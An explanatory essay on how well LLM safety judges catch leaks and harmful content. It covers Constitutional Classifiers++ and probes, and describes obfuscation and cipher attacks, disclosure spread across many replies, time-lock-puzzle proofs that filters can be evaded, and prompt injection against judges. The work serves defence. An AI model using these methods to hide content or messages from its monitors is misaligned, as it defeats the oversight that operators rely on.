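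Most live filters never face such a challenge because they read a draft, return a verdict and keep no memory of it. A filter could face one if a company let users appeal a moderation decision to the same judge, or if a software agent received the judge's reasons for blocking an action and was allowed to reply.

A chatbot can create a milder version by accident. If the shop tells a customer why it blocked a reply and the customer objects, a judge that reads the whole conversation sees its earlier reasoning along with the objection. The shop can avoid this by keeping verdicts out of the conversation and sending appeals to a person or to a fresh judge that sees only the disputed content.

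### Why does framing change a verdict?

Researchers have offered several explanations, with varying experimental support. One is that judges learn to rely on surface cues. Safe replies in training data often contain apologies and refusals, so a judge may come to treat an apology as a sign of safety even when harmful text follows it.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this with 11 judges. They showed each judge two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. Nine judges favoured the copy with the apology, and one, Command R, favoured the copy without it. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the apology was almost total, with a net score of 97 on a scale from −100 to 100. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from different models. There, adding apologies to one model's answers raised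 its win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) supports the same explanation with evidence from inside guard models. The researchers kept the request and the harmful content fixed, varied only a short refusal cue, and identified internal components through which the cue affects the verdict. They could then suppress those components. Reliance on surface cues would also explain why a refusal at the start of a reply misled both GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4.

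Another explanation is that judges defer to what they are told about the context. Llama Guard 4's response to a claimed educational setting fits this, but the model could also be reacting to a surface cue, because educational language is common in harmless text. Zhou and colleagues used only one version of the claim, and it combined several elements, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Judges evidently don't accept every claim that sounds official, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding a fake authoritative source did not make most judges rate a reply as safer, and some rated it as less safe.

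In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told the judge, in a sentence added to its instructions, what would happen to the model under evaluation. Across three judges and two safety benchmarks, the share of replies that the judges called unsafe fell by about three percentage points on average. The largest drop was from 33.1% to 23.3%, on borderline harmful replies, but part of it may be noise because that judge ran with some randomness.

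Gupta and colleagues expected judges to become stricter when told that a high-scoring model would be released to millions of people, but the judges became more lenient here too. This is hard to explain as sensible use of the context. One judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, so an operator who read those explanations would not have discovered the bias. The shop's customers can't edit the judge's instructions, so this weakness matters mainly to operators, who should leave such information out of them.

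Some rubrics may also lead the judge to assess intent, by asking whether a reply is responsible or was meant to help someone cause harm. A framing can then mislead the judge by claiming good intentions. GPT-4o-mini did better with a shorter rubric, which shows that the instructions matter but doesn't establish that intent was the problem, since the longer rubric also told the judge to focus on content. The rubric also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b received the longer rubric and stayed within their noise floors, while Llama Guard 4 was misled without a custom rubric.

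Surface cues are therefore the best-supported explanation, especially for apologies and refusals. Deference to context may contribute, but the experiments have not clearly separated it from surface cues. But a judge that ignored all context could not follow a legitimate change in the rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found this fault in some guard models.

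## Why might a judge fail to recognise protected content at all?

A judge can ignore every apology, disclaimer and claim in a text and still let protected content through, because it can't always tell that the content is there. Suppose the shop's customer and chatbot agree on a private cipher, and the chatbot uses it to send the discount code. A judge that reads only that reply sees a harmless sentence, so it applies its rubric correctly and still misses the code. A clearer rubric made GPT-4o-mini much harder to mislead, but it would not help here.

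A judge may fail to recognise protected content for three main reasons. It may lack the context that gives a reply its meaning, the disclosure may extend over many replies, or recovering the meaning may take more computation than the judge can perform.

### Missing context

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were vulnerable to the cipher problem because one classifier read the user's messages and another read only the replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 follow-up by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes two classes of attack that got past this setup. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and the generator puts it back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the generator disguises its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without seeing the request.

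Disguising its output also makes the generator less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions correctly. Under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and about half under the other. The researchers worry about this variation because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The loss of accuracy also protects complicated instructions better than short secrets, since a chatbot that can barely reason while disguising its output may still be able to pass on a ten-character code.

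An exchange classifier closes the gap by reading the output together with the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's version first scores the user's message alone. As the generator writes, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it, and it can stop the reply at any point. It reuses stored calculations from earlier batches to limit the computation needed. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the generator starts to answer, because the reassembled pieces tend to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. The classifier can also spot a substitute word more easily when it sees the message that introduced it.

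Testers attacked the old and new designs by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The next two subsections explain the two later systems in the table.

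| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Added compute (old system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

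The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old system, but only two were found, which is too few to establish a difference. If the systems had been equally vulnerable, chance would have produced a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different generators, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to attack. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

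### Checking most traffic cheaply

The new design used about 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model read the whole exchange. To reduce this, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Since a flag from the first classifier only triggers a second check, the operator can set its threshold low without annoying users.

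Anthropic's first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer second-stage model and faster software, which together reduced the cost by a factor of three.

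The second stage of a cascade never receives a violation that the first stage misses, so it cannot correct the error. If the first stage catches 98% of violations and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collection.

None of the attacks that bounty testers found on the cascade could get answers to all eight questions in close to the detail an unguarded model would give. However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The rates in the table therefore measure what bounty testers found, and a skilled attacker with more resources could do better.

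### Reading the generator's internal state

The last system in the table replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which reads the generator's internal state instead of its text. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

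p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ contains the activations from all layers at the current token, W contains the weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A probe takes very little extra computation to run because the generator has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion calculations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

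Training the probe is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the examples that contain it carry the label "harmful". To avoid this, the researchers gave each token t its own weight in the training penalty:

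wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ), summed over all tokens s

In this formula, zₜ is the probe's score before conversion into a probability, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The researchers set τ to 1, so a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can then score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. The averaging stops a single odd token from triggering a block.

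The probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two external classifiers, whose scores were more alike.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to the external classifier. The verdict on those depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would be 50 of the shop's 100,000 monthly replies. Cunningham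 and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the earlier classifiers in 2025. But the newer paper also gives a figure of 0.073% for the old design, so the improvement from the new design is much smaller than that comparison suggests.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. A single vulnerability is not enough to show that the system is safer than the old cascade, but it added only 3.5% as much compute as the cascade did, with no sign of a loss in security.

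A company that rents a model normally can't see its activations, so the shop could use a probe only if it ran the generator itself or its provider offered one. The shop would also need a probe trained on its own rule, because Anthropic's was trained to recognise content about weapons, which has little in common with a discount code.

### Disclosure spread over many replies

Suppose the shop replaces MAPLE-4827 with a random code of six characters, like the secrets in the SaTML competition. Each character can be any of 62 letters and digits, counting capitals separately, so there are 62⁶ or about 56.8 billion possible codes. The code therefore contains

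log₂(62⁶) = 6 × log₂(62) ≈ 35.7 bits

of information. A yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the remaining possibilities supplies one bit, so 36 truthful answers are enough to identify the code. After ten answers about 55 million codes remain, after 20 about 54,000, after 30 about 53, and after 36 only one.

None of these answers contains the code or any of its characters. The first answer improves the odds of a random guess from one in 57 billion to one in 28 billion, so a judge that considered it alone could reasonably call it harmless. This disclosure also falls outside the definition of a leak as an output that decodes to protected content, unless the decoder reads all the answers together.

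Wrong answers would slow the attacker down without preventing the disclosure. If the chatbot answered wrongly 10% of the time at random, each answer would supply at most

1 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits

and the attacker would need at least about 67 answers instead of 36.

An exchange classifier can detect the pattern if all the questions come in one conversation, but not if the customer spreads them over several. The shop can easily fix this by forbidding any answer about the code's properties, without inconveniencing honest customers, who never need such answers. Dangerous knowledge is harder to protect because the individual facts behind it often have ordinary uses.

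Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, developed a general account of this problem. Most safety tests ask whether an attacker can force a model to produce a forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues instead consider an attacker who tries to infer a forbidden answer from permitted outputs. They measure success by the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the conversation:

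leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The ratio measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and multiplying by p_after reduces the score if the attacker is still unsure. With logarithms to base 2, a rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but gives only 0.03 bits.

This measure would give the shop little warning. After 30 of the 36 answers, the attacker has a one in 53 chance of guessing the random code, and the measured leakage is only about 0.57 bits. After all 36, it is 35.7 bits. The low score after 30 answers is reasonable if the attacker gets only one guess at the till, but by then the chatbot has revealed 30 of the code's 35.7 bits. An operator watching for this kind of attack would do better to track how many possible codes remain.

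Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and used the same guard model to filter the inputs and outputs of a larger chatbot. A small attacking model then either tried a standard jailbreak or asked several innocent-looking questions and combined the answers. Combining answers leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, with a statistically significant difference in three. With one attacking model, the average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak.

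An attack typically took six exchanges, and the guard model rarely flagged any of them when the attacker split up the question. It raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak. These results compare the attacking model only with its own unaided performance, so they don't show how much it could have learned from a textbook or a search engine. They also come from a multiple-choice quiz, which is much easier than building a weapon.

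### What would a guarantee require?

A guarantee against this kind of attacker has to limit the expected leakage over every reply the attacker can obtain. Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that holds each reply to a leakage of at most ε and has no memory of earlier replies, like a judge that sees one reply at a time. Over k replies, they prove that the total leakage is at most

k × ε + a term for dependence between the replies

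The extra term is zero if the replies are independent given the attacker's initial beliefs. Even then, the total permitted leakage grows with every reply. To keep the total within one bit over 100 replies, the judge would have to limit each reply to 0.01 bits.

Limiting how much information a chatbot's replies may leak can make it useless. The paper describes a filter that stays within the limit, ε, by randomly replacing replies with blanks. The share of real replies it can return is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing reply. If that reply would leak one bit and ε is 0.01 bits, the filter can return a real reply only 1% of the time, and honest users get 1% of the value. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit on how much any filter that guarantees such a leakage limit can teach an honest user whose question is close to a forbidden one.

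No operator could calculate these quantities for a real chatbot, because they would need to know what every attacker already believes and check every combination of questions. Still, the analysis shows that a judge of single replies lacks a record of how much the same person has already learned. Closing a session after several blocks doesn't make up for this if the judge never blocks anything. A judge that reviewed all of a customer's conversations together would be more likely to recognise protected content, but it would lose that advantage if the customer opened another account.

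### Meaning that takes too much computation to recover

A judge that sees the whole conversation may still lack the computing power to interpret it. Operators usually choose a judge smaller than the generator because it has to read every reply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some generators no such judge can work, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

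Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. They show that for any source of harmless prompts with enough variety, there can be a second source, about as quick to run, and a language model that gives harmful answers to the second source's prompts. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. In the version that the paper uses, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

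r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without p and q, the only known way to get the answer is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. More computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The creator can use p and q to shorten the exponent first, by taking the remainder of 2ᵗ after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. Anyone else must square ten times to reach the same answer. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and a much larger t.

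The second source locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the result in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a string of random digits determines what it writes. Encrypted text looks random, so it can replace those digits without making the prompt look unusual. The model being guarded can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and read the request. The filter can recover the digits too, but has no time to solve the puzzle. A fast filter that could tell these prompts from ordinary ones would also provide a fast way to tell locked messages from random digits, which is impossible under the assumption.

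Ball and colleagues prove three related theorems. Two use weaker assumptions but require the attacker and the model to cooperate. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone use a published key to encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read.

| What the filter reads | Key that the attacker uses | Assumption | Filters that fail |
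|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that run significantly faster than the model |
| Prompt | A secret key shared with the model | One-way functions exist | Any that run in polynomial time |
| Prompt | The model's public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists | Any that run in polynomial time |
| Prompt and output | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model |

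Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which includes almost every practical algorithm.

The theorem about outputs sounds the most relevant to judges because it covers filters more powerful than the generator. It defines harm by an output's eventual effects in the world, which neither the generator nor the filter can look up. The paper's hypothetical example is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. In the proof, an output counts as harmful if it contains a harmful message locked by a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the generator takes to run.

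The theorem is therefore a poor guide to leaks, because a leak hurts the shop only if somebody can read it, and a customer could not solve such a puzzle either. A judge with the same information and computing power as the customer could, in principle, decode anything the customer can. The more serious risk is a customer who has a key the judge lacks, as in the theorem about secret keys.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

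Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles, one-way functions or public-key encryption exist, and research in the autumn of 2026 overturned a related belief. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that the hypothesis is false.

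The theorems on filtering do not depend on that hypothesis. It was about the hardest cases, while encryption needs problems that are hard in typical cases. A problem can also take less than exponential time and still be impractical to solve. The best known methods for factoring large numbers have been faster than exponential for decades, yet RSA encryption, which relies on factoring being hard, has remained in use.

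In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms but said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, the New York Times has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography.

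The repeated-squaring puzzle doesn't use elliptic curves, and the theorem about public keys holds as long as any one scheme is secure. A fast way to factor large numbers would be more damaging, because a filter could then find p and q and use the creator's shortcut. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles that could replace the old ones and are based on lattices, a different branch of mathematics.

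Anthropic published four papers on lattices on November 30. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two lattice-based standards, while the other three support the security of such systems. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The assumptions behind all four theorems therefore still stand. The safest is that one-way functions exist, since it would be false only if nearly all modern encryption failed.

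### How far does the impossibility result apply?

The theorems show that no outside filter can make certain generators safe, but they don't measure how often a given judge will fail with a given chatbot. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. They built it to unlock hidden messages, and no company has a reason to build such a chatbot. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed theoretical.

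Unlike real generators, their model also answers with its full ability once it has unlocked a request. Disguise removed between half and most of Claude Opus 4's advantage over guessing. The problem is therefore milder in practice. A large generator can follow some disguises that a small judge can't, but it usually performs worse when it uses them.

A filter might also rewrite prompts instead of only accepting or rejecting them, which could scramble a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this defence also fails if the message can survive the rewriting, as a robust watermark would. But nobody has yet made a watermark that provably survives every kind of rewriting.

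The theorems cover only filters that work from outside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from such filters alone. Anthropic's probe reads the generator's activations, so the theorems don't cover it. A generator that had just decoded a hidden request would probably represent that request internally, where a probe might detect it. Neither paper tests this, but it is a reason to expect probes to catch some disguised requests that a judge using the same amount of compute would miss.

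### Secrets that influence unrelated writing

A generator can also reveal a secret unprompted, in writing unrelated to it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", and told them not to mention or hint at it. Each model then wrote short stories on subjects of its own choice. The secret word did not appear in any of them.

A second copy of the same model read two stories and had to choose the one written with a particular secret. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Five of the seven models scored between 64% and 79%, with Llama 4 the highest and Claude Opus 4.6 close behind. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% and 45%, slightly worse than guessing. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the secret without being given any options, and it succeeded for 45 of 210 stories.

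Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the secret. Readers could now name the word in only two of the 210 cases. But in the test with two stories, every model except DeepSeek V3.2 scored well below 50%, because the writer had moved conspicuously far from its secret. GPT-5.4 scored 8.8%, so a reader who reversed each choice would have been right 91% of the time.

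A judge that sees only one output at a time can't fix this, as stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6 show. When told to hide its secret word, the model set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. The story whose secret word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A judge given this secret word would have found nothing suspicious in that story, but someone who read all 15 could have worked out which one was hiding "lighthouse".

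The reader's ability also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 87% of the time when reading DeepSeek's stories, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself, so a small judge could pass a text that a stronger model can interpret. Among the Llama models used as writers, those with three and eight billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while readers identified the 70-billion-parameter version's secrets 84% of the time.

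Holtzman and West suggest that the leakage comes from the many free choices in a story, such as the setting and the main character's job. To avoid a word, the model has to keep track of it, and the word then influences choices between options that are otherwise about equally likely. Their results for other kinds of writing fit this explanation. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because the models kept repeating stock jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked words in five-paragraph essays, which have a fixed structure.

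The experiment used single words with strong associations and had no human readers. A code such as MAPLE-4827 might nudge a story towards trees or autumn, but its digits have no obvious theme. Still, the study of inadvertent leakage recovered protected numbers from answers to unrelated questions, so numbers can leak too. The shop's chatbot mostly answers narrow questions about orders and returns, which give it far fewer free choices than writing a story would.

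## Does a judge share the weaknesses of the model it checks?

If a customer can manipulate a chatbot into revealing a secret, and the same manipulation works on the judge, the judge adds little protection. There are two reasons to expect the models to share weaknesses. The judge receives its rubric and the text it assesses through the same channel, so untrusted text can influence it much as a customer's message influences the chatbot. Companies also train language models on similar data in similar ways, so different models may fail on the same cases.

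A judge can be easy to manipulate without sharing the chatbot's weaknesses. If the text that manipulated the judge had no effect on the chatbot, an attacker would still have to fool both at once. The protection a judge adds therefore depends on how often the two models fail together.

### Why can't a judge fully separate its rubric from the text?

Ordinary software can keep instructions apart from data. When the shop's website looks up a customer by name, it can use a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if a visitor has typed a database command there. Without this protection, the database may run the visitor's command, an attack called SQL injection.

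In prompt injection, a model treats untrusted text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no protection against this equivalent to the protection available against SQL injection. It gives the example of a system that scores job applications, where a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. That system is a kind of judge, since it assesses a document against written criteria.

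The shop's judge has the same weakness because of how it processes a draft:

1. The software joins the rubric and the draft into one text, with labels that mark where each begins.
2. It splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers.
3. Each layer of the model updates those numbers using the other tokens in the text, which mixes information from the rubric and the draft.
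4. The model uses the result to assign a probability to each possible next token, and so produces its verdict.

No step forces the model to treat the draft only as material to assess. The labels are also tokens, and they affect the verdict only through what the model has learned about them. A well-trained model usually follows the rubric and ignores commands in the draft, but unusual text can disrupt this learned tendency.

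Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could send commands by whistling. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. This separation is harder for a judge because it has to interpret the draft it checks, while a telephone switch can carry a conversation without interpreting it.

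### What do labels and training change?

Clear labels make injection harder, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that they depend on the model following them, which it may not do without matching training. *ASIDE* (2025) builds the label into each token's representation by rotating the numbers that represent data and leaving those for instructions unchanged. The same word therefore has a different representation in a rubric than in a draft. An attacker who can imitate a written label still can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it. However, the model has to learn to treat rotated tokens as data, and later layers process both kinds of token together.

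Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which ranks the system's instructions first, then the developer's, the user's, and finally text that comes back from tools. The model considers each source in that order. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next source, then

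Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the shop's rubric requires the verdict "unsafe" for any draft that reveals the code, a sentence in the draft asking for "safe" conflicts with the rubric and has no effect. But if the rubric is vague enough to allow either verdict, there is no conflict, and the judge should obey the sentence under this rule. Priority is therefore not the same as separation, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of instruction priority, treats them as related but distinct properties. A rubric should state that nothing in the draft is an instruction.

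To train GPT-5-Mini in this way, Guo and colleagues used another model to write conflicting messages, test them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revise them. Short programs graded the replies, because the model might have learned to exploit a language-model judge. Across 16 tests, the share of replies that respected the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. On a benchmark of Gandalf-style password attacks, the model scored 98% to 99% even before the extra training, which suggests that old attacks are much easier to resist than new ones. The training also made the model slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%.

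Some social engineering could still work on a judge that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly. A claim that the material is for a university course is not an instruction, so it creates no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. The judge has to decide whether the claim is true and whether it matters.

### How much does a second check add?

Suppose that two checks each miss a share p of leaks. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same leaks. The share that both miss is

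joint miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² term is the share that both would miss by chance, and the other term is the extra overlap that comes from correlation. If p is 5% and the errors are independent, both checks miss 0.05² = 0.25% of leaks. If r is 0.5, they both miss

0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%

One check would let through 50 of 1,000 leaks. Adding a second, independent check would reduce this to two or three, but if the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.5, about 26 would still get through.

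The same formula applies to a chatbot and its judge. Suppose that 5% of attacks can make the chatbot reveal the code and 5% can make the judge accept a reply that reveals it. With a correlation of 0.5, 2.625% of attacks succeed against both, so the judge misses 52.5% of the chatbot's leaks. An operator who tested the judge on an unrelated collection of leaks might measure a false negative rate of 5%, then find that it misses more than half of the leaks that attackers cause.

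*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that reducing the correlation between two models' errors doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors they share, because that number also depends on the models' accuracy. For example, if two checks each miss 10% of leaks and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, 2.8% of leaks get past both. If each misses 3% and the correlation is 0.6, only 1.8% do.

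### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

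Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

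The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value for r, because a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer. For a safety judge, the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong on the same case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is closer to r. It compares how often two models agree (c_obs) with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree (c_exp):

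κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. It corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy, because otherwise accurate models would look alike just from usually being right. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases. If two judges with that accuracy agreed on 91% of cases, and each verdict counted as fully certain, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When both judges have the same error rate, as here, the score equals r.

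Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. They used multiple-choice questions, so the trend may differ for free text or safety verdicts.

The trend may have continued. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), the average agreement score was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. However, half of the 2026 models were frontier models and none of the 2024 ones were, so the comparison doesn't separate age from capability. Newer models also agreed more with human readers, by a similar factor, so some of the growing agreement between models may come from their becoming better at the task.

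Using a judge from a different model family reduces shared errors only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mix of mostly easy questions. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. If the mixed-question correlations applied to two leak checks that each miss 5% of leaks, both checks would miss the same leak 2.8% of the time if they used models from one family, and 2.4% if they used models from different families.

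### One model as both generator and judge

The simplest judge is the chatbot's own model, called again with a rubric. Gandalf's LLM checker worked this way, and Pfister and colleagues suspected that the same attacks could fool both calls. The two calls may not always fail together, because writing a reply and judging one are different tasks with different instructions. But if the model can't recognise the code in some disguise, it will miss it in both roles.

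A model may also favour its own work. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges, which marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. After the researchers accounted for the models' real accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 67%, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

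Shared mistakes can produce this pattern even if the judge has no bias toward similar models. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Studies disagree about whether judges favour their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can make real quality look like bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM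 Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when the names were hidden. The judges favoured any text labelled with their own name, whether or not they had written it.

The difference may arise because the medical answers were ordinary text, while Chae and colleagues used sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, which have no writing style. This suggests that judges respond to style, or to ideas about quality that they share with the writer. Familiar wording doesn't seem to fully explain the preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own outputs on a coding benchmark when only the texts most predictable to them were compared, although the remaining effect on a health benchmark was tiny.

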